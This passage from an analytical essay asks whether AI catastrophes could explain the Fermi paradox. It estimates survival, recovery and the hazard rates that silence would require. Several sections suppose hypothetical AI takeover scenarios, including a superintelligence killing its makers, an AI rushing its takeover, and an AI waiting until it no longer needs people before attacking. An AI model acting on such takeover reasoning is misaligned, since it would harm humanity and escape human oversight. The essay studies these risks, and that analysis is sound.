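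Rodriguez acknowledged that the groups would not be fully independent, because a nuclear winter would affect them all. If one event had a 20 percent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 20 percent, however many groups there were. Rodriguez also worried that survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection, leaving each group too small to last.

Hanson's analysis depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, an event slightly stronger than one that killed most people would kill them all, but if some people were far better protected than others, some would survive a much wider range of events. Hanson therefore suggested special refuges to increase these differences.

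Hanson was more worried than Rodriguez about very large disasters. The number of wars that kill more than *s* people seems to fall in proportion to *s*^−0.41. If so, about 39 percent as many wars exceed a death toll ten times as high, and most of the expected deaths therefore come from the very largest wars. But no war on record has killed most of humanity, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far.

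### From survival to industry

Rodriguez's estimates concern extinction and do not address whether survivors would ever rebuild an industrial society. If they only farmed for the next 300 million years, they would send no more signals into space than an extinct species, so a permanent failure to rebuild would also count as a Great Filter.

Rodriguez expected leftover food and other goods to last some survivors between a year and a decade, a "grace period" in which they could learn to farm and fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, but survivors without such skills would have a harder time. The members of the Franklin expedition starved in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did, and explorers in Australia died surrounded by plants they could not prepare safely.

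Technical knowledge might last longer than the ability to use it. Survivors could use library books to learn how to make steel, but a village that needed everyone in the fields could not spare anyone to make it. Chip plants would take far longer to rebuild than simpler technology, some of which would come back quickly. Prisoners in the Second World War, for example, built working radios out of razor blades, pencil graphite and cigarette-pack foil.

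Fuel is a more serious obstacle, because industrial society grew up on coal that was easy to reach, and miners have already taken much of it. Survivors would have to rely on deeper coal, charcoal, running water, wind or sunlight, but they would find huge amounts of refined metal in the ruins. Hanson thought that used-up resources "would probably matter little", since growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. That evidence comes from societies that could import what they lacked, so it offers little reassurance about a world without trade.

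Hanson estimated that humanity could return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years of regaining the growth rate of early farmers, who doubled in number about every thousand years. Twenty doublings would turn 10,000 people into 10 billion. The estimate excludes the time needed to restart farming. If the survivors lost agriculture, their population might grow as slowly as that of early hunter-gatherers, which took about a quarter of a million years to double.

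They would probably have that long. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that the chance of natural hazards causing human extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. That comes to less than 2.3 percent over 20,000 years and less than 25 percent over 250,000. The risk would be higher at first, while there were few survivors, but there would be time for many attempts, since 300 million years is long enough for 15,000 recoveries at a rate of one every 20,000 years.

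History gives mixed evidence about whether people would industrialize again. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it would probably reinvent it. Industrialization began only once, but it spread around the world within two centuries, which left other societies little time to develop it separately. Its single origin is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to repeat.

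### Whether another species could take over

If every human died, another mammal might evolve an advanced society, which Hanson thought possible within a few million years. How likely this is depends on which steps leading to humanity were hard.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the evolution of intelligent life required a small number of very improbable steps. In his model, each step would on average take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so hardly any planet completes them all. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) lists the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*.

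Human extinction would undo only the last of these. If evolving another such species takes *w* years on average, and Earth stays habitable for another *t* years, the chance that it happens in time is

1 − exp(−*t*/*w*).

Hanson's 1998 figure for *t* is 300 million years. If the average wait is 10 billion years, as it might be for a hard step, the chance that it ends within *t* is about 3 percent. If the average wait is 50 million years, the chance is over 99 percent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give a longer limit, because they think the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable to animals within several billion years. With 3 billion years left, the hard step would have a 26 percent chance.

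Mills and colleagues argued in a 2025 critique, summarized by Prokopenko and colleagues, that there may have been no hard steps. In their view, humans appeared when they did because the Earth had only recently become suitable for them, after a series of global environmental changes. A development that happened only once need not have been improbable, because the first species to achieve it may have prevented others from doing so, much as the first industrial societies did. If Mills and colleagues are right, human extinction could leave the conditions for intelligence in place and remove the main competitor.

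Prokopenko and colleagues disagree, proposing two great obstacles, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter is a product of the code, so the two have to emerge together. Their mathematical analysis suggests that evolution can get past such an obstacle only along a narrow path. If humans died out, other animals would still have the genetic code but would have to develop language. Human survivors of a collapse would already have both, which is a good reason to expect collapse to be much less final than extinction. However, the theory is a conjecture and includes no estimate of how long another species would take.

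The type of catastrophe also matters. A disease that infected only humans would leave apes, elephants and crows unharmed. Extreme heating might kill all the larger animals, and large brains would then have to evolve again from smaller animals. According to Hanson, the largest brains have doubled in size about every 35 million years over the last half billion years. At that rate, animals with brains an eighth as large would need about 105 million years to catch up, although a big brain does not guarantee language or hands.

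Whether extinction would be permanent affects how well AI could explain why we see no alien civilizations. If human-level intelligence is very hard to evolve, extinction is probably permanent, but few civilizations will have existed for AI to destroy. If it is easy to evolve, there may have been many civilizations, but a planet that lost one could well produce another, so AI could be a strong filter only if it also destroyed nearly all the replacements.

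### Whether abandoned machines could restart

An AI that stops for lack of electricity may still exist on disks in thousands of buildings. To run again, it would need a readable copy, working computers, a power supply and something to switch it on. Survivors could provide all of these for a while. Rodriguez notes that they could scavenge generators from building sites, and that a dam as robust as the Hoover Dam might in theory supply power for several years with nobody running it. A community that badly needed medical or farming advice would have a good reason to restart an old model.

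The chance to restart an AI would not last. If half of the remaining chips failed every ten years, a stock of a million would be down to about one after 200 years. That rate is only an illustration, and chips kept cool and dry might last longer, but almost no electronic equipment would last anywhere near Hanson's 20,000 years. Even a restarted AI would become an expanding successor only if it could become self-sufficient in time.

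The most dangerous leftovers would be machines that had been self-sufficient before a fault stopped them. A timer or local controller might restart a factory after an interruption, with every robot still in place. If that happened within a few years, the machines could resume copying themselves, and the catastrophe would have left a successor.

People who recovered after thousands of years would have to build their own computers. Books about AI could survive much longer than the chips and might help them build AI sooner than their ancestors did. If those books explained how to make an AI but not why the last one had ended in disaster, the second era of AI could be more dangerous than the first.

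## How often these catastrophes would have to happen

AI catastrophes could explain why we see no alien civilizations only if they permanently ended almost every civilization that built advanced AI. The share AI would have to destroy depends on how many such civilizations there have been. If there were ten, AI might need to destroy nine. If there were a million, destroying 99.9 percent would still leave a thousand, any of which could spread visibly.

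### The pass rate that silence requires

Let *N* now be the number of civilizations within view that have reached advanced AI, and let *s* be the pass rate. The expected number of expansions is *N* × *s*. If the civilizations' fates are independent, the chance that none of them expands is

(1 − *s*)^*N*,

which is close to exp(−*Ns*) when *s* is small. The sky has a 90 percent chance of being empty if the expected number of expansions is 0.1, a 37 percent chance if it is 1, and a 5 percent chance if it is 3. If it is 10, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Silence is therefore likely only if *s* is around 1/*N* or less.

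*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses the same exponential for the chance that a survey of the sky finds no expanding civilization. Its pass rate allows for every kind of failure, including voluntarily abandoning technology, so AI would not have to cause all of them.

Nobody knows *N*. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) suggest there may be around 10^22 planets able to support life. If one in a trillion of them produced a civilization that reached advanced AI, *N* would be 10 billion, and the pass rate could be at most about one in 10 billion.

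Finding life elsewhere would suggest that *N* is large and the pass rate therefore low. Verendel and Häggström confirmed this reasoning assuming that the chances of passing the different stages are unrelated. When they instead assumed that a universe is either favourable to complexity at every stage or hostile to it at every stage, finding life raised their estimate of the pass rate. They thought this second assumption too extreme, but the result shows how much the conclusion depends on prior beliefs.

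### From the pass rate to a yearly risk

By the hazard formula, a civilization facing a yearly hazard of *h* has an exp(−*hT*) chance of getting through *T* years. If every civilization that gets through later expands, this is also the pass rate, so *hT* must be at least ln *N*.

| Civilizations reaching advanced AI | Highest pass rate that makes silence likely | Hazard × years | Yearly hazard, if the danger lasts 50 years |
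|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 28% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 23.0 | 46% |

A hazard of 28 percent a year would end about a quarter of the surviving civilizations every year for half a century. If the period of dependence lasted only ten years, roughly as Cotra forecasts for Earth, the hazard would have to be 138 percent a year. (A hazard can exceed 100 percent because it is a continuous rate. This one would end about three quarters of the survivors each year.)

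The forecasts that have alarmed the public are mostly much lower. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or about 1/26 of the rate needed to silence a million civilizations in 50 years. Such forecasts also include catastrophes in which the AI would survive and expand.

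A small annual risk can end almost all civilizations if it lasts long enough. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example in which a million people could each end their civilization, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is then about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, half of all civilizations would be gone within about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would still be communicating after 56,000 years. This might not work as a Great Filter, though, because a civilization could expand long before then. One that needed 200 years to settle other worlds would have an 82 percent chance of surviving long enough to do so.

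A hazard high enough to act as a filter over a few decades ought to be noticeable. At 28 percent a year, a civilization would have only a 6 percent chance of lasting ten years, so ten uneventful years would be good evidence that the hazard was lower. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) complicates this inference with the possibility that random noise in somebody's brain might once have caused a stray thought that prevented a nuclear war. If humanity has survived only through flukes like that, nuclear weapons could still destroy practically every civilization, and only the lucky ones would be left to observe their good record. But a civilization that had survived a hazard that high would probably remember many close calls.

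All these figures also assume that there is no recovery after a catastrophe. According to *Two Types of Future Filters*, life on Earth has another 1.5 billion years in which to produce an advanced species again. If recovery followed 99 percent of catastrophes, the pass rate for each attempt would have to be about a hundred times lower than the table shows.

### Ten civilizations with Leech's odds

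In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech gave probabilities for a single civilization, which Leech admitted were invented. Leech put the chance that weapons ruin both the biosphere and the AIs at 20 percent, the chance that an AI does the same by rushing its takeover at 5 percent, and the chance that the AI survives but stays quiet at 2 percent. These add up to a 27 percent chance that AI prevents a civilization from becoming visible.

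A reply to Leech pointed out that 27 percent shrinks very fast when the same thing has to happen everywhere. For *n* independent civilizations, the chance is

0.27^*n*.

The probability is 7 percent for two civilizations, 0.14 percent for five, and about 2 in a million for ten. Excluding the quiet AIs, which don't count as catastrophes without a successor, lowers the last figure to about 1 in a million.

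This calculation is a little unfair to Leech, because it assumes that only AI stops civilizations from expanding. Some of the other 73 percent might stay at home or die of something else. If half of them did, each civilization would have a 63.5 percent chance of not expanding, and the chance that none of ten expanded would be about 1 percent. With a hundred civilizations, the chance would again be negligible. So the reply is right about the main point, provided the civilizations' fates are independent.

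### Known differences and shared uncertainty

The reply also brought up variation between civilizations. Its effect depends on whether civilizations differ from one another or are all alike in some respect we are unsure about.

Suppose first that five of the ten have a 44 percent chance of ending in silence and the other five have a 10 percent chance, so the average is still 27 percent. The chance that all ten are silent is then 0.44^5 × 0.10^5, or about 1 in 6 million, compared with about 1 in 500,000 when they all had the same odds. For a given average, such differences always make complete silence less likely.

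The number of civilizations that survive depends mostly on the safest ones. Suppose 990,000 civilizations face a hazard of 28 percent a year for 50 years, while another 10,000 are careful enough to keep theirs down to 1 percent a year. About one of the ordinary civilizations would survive, along with about 6,000 of the careful ones. An AI filter would therefore have to be nearly as dangerous to the most cautious civilizations as to typical ones.

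Now suppose that all civilizations have the same chance of ending in silence, but nobody knows what it is. There is a 10 percent chance that the rate is 1 everywhere, perhaps because every advanced AI has the same fatal flaw, and a 90 percent chance that it is 0.19. The average is again about 27 percent. But the chance that all ten civilizations are silent is now

0.1 × 1^10 + 0.9 × 0.19^10,

which is about 10 percent. It would still be about 10 percent for a million civilizations, because the first term never shrinks.

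Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, apply the same mathematics to the possibility that astronomers have overlooked alien civilizations. A large number of observations soon makes up for errors that occur independently, but more observations do not help if all of them could fail for the same reason.

Uncertainty about a catastrophe rate shared by all civilizations makes the AI explanation workable only if that rate might be extremely close to 1. If the rate were 99 percent everywhere, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of ten civilizations expanded, but about 10,000 out of a million would expand. Believing that AI is "probably very dangerous everywhere" is therefore not enough to explain why we see no expanding civilizations.

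Silence also doesn't prove that the shared flaw exists, because there may have been no other civilizations to destroy. Suppose there is an even chance of no other civilizations or a million, and separately a 10 percent chance that AI destroys every civilization that builds it. Seeing no aliens practically rules out the combination of many civilizations and survivable AI, so the chance that AI is always fatal rises from 10 to about 18 percent. If we had started out 90 percent sure that there were no other civilizations, it would rise only to 11 percent. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* argues more generally that seeing no aliens rules out the theory that there is no filter but does not change the odds between an early filter and a late one.

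### How much of the filter a catastrophe supplies

Losses look very different when they are measured against the whole filter. If a danger ends a fraction *L* of civilizations, its contribution in powers of ten is

−log₁₀(1 − *L*).

Hanson's eleven-step sketch puts the whole filter at 22 powers of ten.

| Share of civilizations lost | Powers of ten supplied | Share of a filter of 22 powers |
|---|---|---|
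| 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 27% | 0.14 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1 | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 14% |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 27% |

The whole filter would require about 160 separate dangers, each as deadly as Leech's 27 percent. Hanson made a similar point about claims that civilizations either destroy themselves or become too peaceful to expand. Nearly all civilizations would have to do this for it to explain a substantial part of the filter, because even a substantial fraction doing so would explain only a small part.

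A partial filter can still be a grave danger to the people facing it. In Lewis's googol example, AI destroys nine in ten civilizations, but this accounts for only one of the 101 factors of ten that make up the whole filter.

An empty sky is very weak evidence for a partial filter. Suppose that if AI were harmless, there would be an average of one expanding civilization within view. The chance of seeing none would then be 37 percent. If AI destroyed 27 percent of civilizations and left no successors, the chance would be 48 percent. An empty sky is only 1.3 times as likely in the second case, so estimates of the danger from AI have to come from studying AI.

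*The Great Filter isn't magic either* argues that, when choosing which dangers to study, a paper that lowers the estimated risk of a catastrophe could make it a more plausible Great Filter than a paper that raises the estimate. In its hypothetical example, the accepted chance of nuclear war destroying a civilization is 10 percent, and two papers revise it. One lowers the figure to 5 percent after finding that earlier estimates overlooked important facts. The other uses a great deal of data and excellent models to establish that the figure is 20 percent. All of these figures are far too low for a Great Filter. But the first paper suggests that researchers may have missed other things too, so the estimate could still be badly wrong, whereas the second leaves less room for a large error.

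The same reasoning makes AI a better candidate than asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists know fairly well. The post excludes AI as a filter, but the usual reason for excluding it does not apply to an AI that perishes too. Still, a better candidate than asteroids can be a weak one, and wide uncertainty about the rate does not by itself make 99.9999 percent likely.

### Whether silence needs a late filter at all

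There may never have been any other civilizations, in which case no catastrophe is needed to explain their absence. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as known values. People multiply together their best guesses for how often planets form, how often life begins and so on, get a large number of civilizations, and then look for something that destroys them all. Sandberg and colleagues consider such explanations highly speculative, and note that even if 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, this "would do little to resolve the paradox."

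Their toy model shows where the reasoning goes wrong. In it, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine numbers, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. With that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of its having none would be 3.7 × 10^−44.

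But the true values could be lower, and a few low ones are enough to make the product tiny. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew all nine numbers at random from the range, the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of the draws. The average number of civilizations was still 100, because a minority of draws produced a great many. The uncertainty is again shared, because the nine numbers are the same for every star. If one of them is very low, it is low throughout the galaxy.

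For their actual estimate, they replaced single guesses with ranges that reflected what scientists know. The widest range by far was for the rate at which life begins, which they treated as uncertain by about 200 powers of ten because nobody understands the chemistry well. Before accounting for the lack of visible aliens, they found a 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raised the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The highest figures use the fact that no aliens have settled our part of the galaxy.

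This result came largely from the extreme range for the origin of life. To check whether they had been too pessimistic about the other factors, Sandberg and colleagues used the most optimistic published guesses for all of them, and still found a 32 percent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. They also tried a second method, which combined other researchers' published guesses so that the result didn't depend on their own judgment. It gave a 30 percent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. These figures are less striking, but even a 10 percent chance is high enough that an empty sky should not be astonishing.

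They also conclude that the filter is probably in the past, and that an empty sky is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. Seeing no aliens should lower our estimates most for the factors we know least about, because those have the most room to be very small. The evidence lowered the median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which observations they used, but lowered the median estimate for the lifetime of civilizations by a factor of 2 at most.

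This conclusion partly reflects the ranges chosen in the paper. The paper assumes that at least 1 percent of intelligent species become detectable, which leaves little room for a catastrophe that stops all but one in a million at that stage. It acknowledges that the conclusion could change if this share were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past covered less than about 7 powers of ten. The possibility of a universal flaw in advanced AI would justify widening the range for this share only if there were independent evidence of such a flaw.

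*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* allows that humanity may be nearly alone, but proposes that the filter might instead be the step from a planetary industry to one that can extend itself into space. To explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, nearly all industrial civilizations would have to fail at that step if there have been many of them. The step could be fairly easy if there have been very few.

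### The argument that the filter is still ahead

Ord helped to argue that an empty sky is no reason for pessimism, but he and Olson find a different reason for pessimism in their paper. Like Grace, they use the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses with many observers like us. If most civilizations fail to expand, more of space stays free for young civilizations like ours to appear in, so the assumption favours low pass rates.

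Their model divides the probability of each possible pass rate by the pass rate itself, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose somebody initially thinks pass rates of 50 percent and 1 percent are equally likely. Dividing gives weights of 1 and 50, so the lower rate becomes about 98 percent likely. Applied to AI, this counts against expanding AIs, as Grace's argument does, and in favour of catastrophes that leave no successor. The effect applies equally to every independent danger that all civilizations face, so it gives no reason to single out AI.

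Finding no expanding civilizations would not reverse this pessimism about the pass rate. In the model, only humanity's own successful expansion would reverse it, and that evidence would come only after humanity had already passed.

The same assumption also favours a low maximum speed for spacecraft, because slow expansion leaves more room for young civilizations too. People can test this prediction sooner. Under the assumption, somebody who thought a limit of 10 percent of the speed of light just as likely as one of 90 percent should become 99.9 percent confident of the lower limit. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star, aimed for 20 percent. Olson and Ord think that evidence that much higher speeds are practical would also discredit their pessimism about survival.

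## Whether the same catastrophe would recur on other worlds

AI could end nearly every civilization only if the same causes were at work on nearly every world. Michael Hart, who estimated how quickly a civilization could cross the galaxy, raised the same objection to explanations based on how aliens behave. One species might lose interest in space travel, but this would not explain why all the others had also stayed home throughout their histories. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calls the mistake of assuming that all alien species behave alike the "monocultural fallacy".

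*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) prefers explanations that need few separate causes. One gamma-ray burst, an extremely powerful flash of radiation, could cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy, whereas nuclear self-destruction would have to happen separately on every planet. AI catastrophes have the same weakness as an explanation unless something makes them happen everywhere. In *Where are they*, Bostrom suggested that the most likely cause would be a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always leads to disaster. Asteroid impacts would not fit this description because some civilizations would escape them by chance.

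### Whether AI always comes before settlement

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI could make advanced civilizations rare because they may develop it before they can settle other planets. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* argues that AI can improve quickly because it depends mainly on computing and data, whereas space travel is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. Superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take many decades or even centuries. If this order is the same everywhere, every civilization faces dangerous AI while all its members still live on one planet and a single disaster can reach them all.

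Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups might use it in weapons and start a nuclear war that ends both biological and artificial civilizations. Later, a superintelligence might kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. But Garrett doubts that a superintelligence would need living beings to support it, and writes that machine civilizations would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration". The second disaster would therefore probably leave a successor that expands into space. Garrett's explanation works only if war comes before superintelligence on nearly every world, which is a much stronger claim than that AI comes before space settlement.

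The paper puts the lifetime of a communicating civilization at 100 to 200 years. Garrett's popular version for The Conversation suggests less than 100, roughly the time from 1960, when humanity could first exchange signals between the stars, to an estimated arrival of superintelligence in 2040. Both dates come from Earth. Using optimistic values in the Drake equation, Garrett finds that the number of civilizations broadcasting in the galaxy is

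*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

where *L* is their lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two, which fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

This explains the lack of signals much better than the lack of expansion. The factor of 0.01 means a new civilization appears about once a century, so about 100 million would have appeared over ten billion years. Silence would then require that only about one in 100 million get through. A short average lifetime does not guarantee this. If the yearly hazard were constant and civilizations lasted 200 years on average, about 700,000 of the 100 million would last at least a thousand years, and many of those might settle other worlds. Garrett notes that biologists prefer far lower values for the origin of life and intelligence, but with those values the galaxy could be silent even if AI never destroyed a civilization.

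Dangerous AI would also have to come before settlement in almost every civilization. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, expects civilizations to develop at very different rates because of their biology, their culture, the kinds of AI they build and any limits they set. If settlement comes an average of 100 years after dangerous AI, and the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 years, settlement would come first in about 2 percent of cases, or 2 million civilizations out of 100 million. For settlement to come first in only one of those civilizations, the standard deviation would have to be less than 18 years.

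Gravity alone could produce large differences between worlds. To reach Earth's escape speed, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second must weigh about 16 times as much with fuel as without it, even ignoring air resistance and other losses. On a planet with the escape speed of Mars, the figure is about 3.5. Its inhabitants might have settled a neighbouring world before they had good computers, although so small a planet might not keep its air long enough for intelligence to evolve.

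Researchers disagree about how similar technological histories would be on different worlds. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mentions one author who questions whether species share a common path and others who argue that the "Singularity", when AI overtakes its makers, is universal. Raiden called AI a natural step in a civilization's progress, and a reader replied that this was a strong claim from "a sample size of one". Garrett's order is probably common, since moving information takes much less energy than moving people, but it needs to be almost universal.

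Garrett's later paper also shows that the radio silence can be explained without a catastrophe. A technology might improve a millionfold between becoming detectable from other stars and becoming obsolete. If its capability doubled every five years, this would take about 100 years, after which the civilization could live on using technology that we cannot detect. Such a short detectable period would explain the lack of signals as well as a short lifetime does, but it would not explain the lack of visible expansion into space.

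### Settlements and probes as an escape

Garrett recommends settling other planets as a protection against AI. People on one planet could survive a disaster on another and learn from it, and they could test dangerous AI at an isolated outpost. Garrett also acknowledges that AI will probably be a key tool for settlement, so the progress that creates the danger could also make settlement possible sooner.

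A settlement would help only if it could survive without supplies from home and had some protection from the kind of disaster that struck there. A war might include attacks on the settlement, and hostile software could reach Mars by radio within minutes. If both planets relied on the same AI, a hidden fault could stop it on both. But a settlement that made its own food, medicines and machines, and kept its AI separate, would have a good chance of surviving most disasters on the home planet. Only a few civilizations would have to manage this for some to expand.

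AI and space industry may also develop together. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes an orbital data-centre satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, with about 120 kilowatts of AI computing. The company was preparing to seek approval for up to a million of them, with a combined capacity of 120 gigawatts. The paper treats these plans as ambitions, and the satellites would depend on replacements from Earth. Still, the plans weaken the view that space technology will fall further behind as AI advances on the ground. Plans for factories on the Moon matter more, because a factory that could make its own replacements might survive the loss of Earth.

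Probes might be easier to build than settlements because they need no food or air. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects a civilization to develop self-replicating technology within a century of radio, possibly before engines for interstellar travel. Ellery points out that a filter that came after self-replicating probes would be irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, since the probes would already be spreading. The probes would need fairly capable AI, which Ellery thinks designers should restrict to prevent wider harm. Ellery may be too optimistic about the date, but a civilization would not have to solve every problem of AI safety before launching a probe.

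Robotics could also develop early enough on other worlds that there would be no period of dependence. Ellery argues that today's language models are poorly suited to the physical world because they do not learn by sensing and moving. Humans may have built language models before capable robots partly because they had put so much writing online. A species that wrote less, or that needed machines to work where its own bodies could not go, might have developed capable robots first.

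### Haste, weapons and hidden flaws

Competition could push many civilizations towards the same mistakes. Garrett argues that countries may adopt AI early to gain an advantage, especially in defence, and neglect safeguards. Some would be tempted to break any treaty they signed. Rivalry is probably widespread among intelligent species, because evolution favours organisms that compete successfully, though they can compete without forming hostile states. A civilization that united under one government before it invented computers would have no military race between countries, although companies or political factions might still rush to adopt AI.

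Raiden thought AI would be a more universal danger than war because any species could make a mistake in building it, while other species might not threaten one another with nuclear weapons as humans have. This argument gives more reason to expect Raiden's unstable AI on other worlds than Garrett's nuclear war.

The laws of physics are the same on every world, so a cheap weapon that could devastate one planet might be available on most others. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, discuss a version of Bostrom's vulnerable world in which a technology is so dangerous that discovering it usually causes an accidental disaster. One of Bostrom's examples is an experiment that creates a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself and destroy the planet. Such a disaster would leave no AI behind,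 but it would count as an AI catastrophe only if AI caused the experiment or made it possible. There is no sign that physics allows such a disaster.

Known weapons depend more on local conditions. Half of any uranium-235, the material in the Hiroshima bomb, decays in about 700 million years. A planet like Earth but two billion years older would have only about a seventh as much left, so making the first bomb would be harder. Pathogens depend even more on local conditions, because their effects depend on the host's biology. A pathogen might spread slowly through a species that lived in small, isolated groups, and one designed to work against humans would be useless against creatures with a different biochemistry. AI might find a deadly pathogen for each species, but it would have to solve a different problem each time.

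Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, considers nuclear weapons an unlikely filter because they are hard to build and humanity has survived them for decades. Bailey also argues that a filter must strike too quickly for a species to respond, which makes AI a stronger candidate than climate change. Speed makes a danger harder to escape, but does not make that danger common to all worlds. Bailey also suggests that the filter might be a hostile AI "moving through the cosmos", which would be an expanding successor.

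Mathematics is as universal as physics, so AI developers on different worlds might overlook the same flaw. Raiden suggested that this could be a well-hidden mistake in an extremely complicated proof that an AI is safe, one that convinces most researchers. Computer checking could catch a faulty step, but not a false assumption about the world. For the flaw to destroy nearly every civilization, nearly all of them would have to rely on the same false assumption, and the flaw would have to destroy the AI as well as its makers. A civilization that built its AI differently might never encounter the flaw.

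### Whether fear would protect a civilization

The economist James Miller raised another objection in the comments on Raiden's post. Many humans fear AI, so other species might fear it too, and some might decide not to build it. Miller thought the filter was more likely to be something that most industrial species do without fear. For example, if building a radio destroyed the planet because of some quirk of physics that nobody could discover before solving string theory, almost every industrial civilization would build one.

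Raiden answered that the flawed safety proof could play the same part, since researchers would stop being afraid once they believed it. This is a good answer if everyone believes the proof, but a cautious species might still wait a few centuries or build AI only on a distant moon.

Turchin suggested that the number of dangers might matter more than any single unexpected danger. People knew of about 100 ways a civilization might end, and many more were probably undiscovered. Miller replied that this was probably right if such dangers had destroyed fewer than 100 civilizations in the galaxy, but that a danger nobody feared was the better explanation if they had destroyed more than, say, 10,000.

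Turchin argued that the dangers would arrive within a short time and affect one another. A civilization might need safe AI quickly to control nanotechnology and biological weapons, but also need as much time as possible to make the AI safe. Perhaps no civilization could resolve so many conflicts in time.

Miller agreed that this could defeat a divided civilization, but asked what would destroy an industrial planet ruled by "King Lee Kuan Yew" (named after Singapore's first prime minister), who lived for a thousand Earth years and could block research into any technology. Turchin answered that the problem might be too complex for simple measures such as banning most technologies. But he was not sure this explained the silence, and was more inclined to think that planets like Earth are rare.

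The arithmetic partly supports Turchin's idea. If each of 100 dangers independently had a 10 percent chance of ending a civilization, only about one civilization in 38,000 would survive them all. Moderate dangers can therefore combine into a strong filter, but AI would be only a small part of it. More civilizations would survive if some were good at avoiding danger in general, as Miller's king might be.

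Miller's king would have to ban AI without banning rockets, since a planet that banned both would also stay silent. The ban could be temporary because, as Bostrom notes, a civilization that starts expanding fifty thousand years late has lost hardly any time. If one civilization in a million had a ruler who kept it safe and later allowed it to spread, about a hundred out of 100 million would expand. Miller seems to have the stronger argument here, unless refusing dangerous technology is itself usually fatal.

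Turchin and Yampolskiy considered the possibility that only AI can manage the risks of synthetic biology, so a civilization that refuses to build AI dies of something else. They accept that a filter still ahead of us must work regardless of a civilization's biology or "level of political coordination". They also quote an argument by Miller and Felton (2017) that earlier civilizations have probably tried the cheapest and most obvious safety measures. If the filter lies ahead, those measures, which may include fear of AI, must usually have failed.

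One suggestion is to choose at random which technologies to develop, in the hope of avoiding whatever killed everyone else. But if this had saved even ten of a hundred earlier civilizations, we should be able to see those ten. Any strategy that works well and that many civilizations try would leave visible survivors, and we see none. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* gives less weight to the worry that others have already tried everything, because hardly anyone in power on Earth takes the Great Filter seriously. A civilization whose leaders did might be unusual, and its plans might not have failed before.

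### How widely the four routes would be shared

Of the four routes, war and weapons of mass destruction have the causes most widely shared across worlds. They do not require a particular AI design or an AI with bad goals, the physics of weapons is the same everywhere, and rivalry is likely to be common. But a world government could prevent war between states, and if nuclear war depends on chance events such as false alarms, it might, like an asteroid impact, happen on one planet but not on another. The strongest candidate for a catastrophe that recurs across worlds is an undiscovered weapon so cheap that AI would put it within almost everyone's reach.

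An AI that breaks down comes next, mainly because a mathematical flaw could in principle affect AIs on every world. But species would differ in how much power they gave to AI, and some could keep the skills to live without it. Turchin also objected to Raiden that a few of the AIs might launch simple probes before they failed.

Bluffing and mistrust could lead to war between rival AIs on any world with several powerful AIs, since neither depends on biology, but not on a world with only one. The outcome of a war would depend on who struck first, how much each side could hide and how quickly it could rebuild, so it is hard to see why both sides would lose every time.

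An early attack by an AI that depends on people seems the least likely to recur, because almost any lasting goal gives an AI a reason to wait until it can operate without them. How long an AI depends on people would also vary from world to world.

### What evidence from one planet can show

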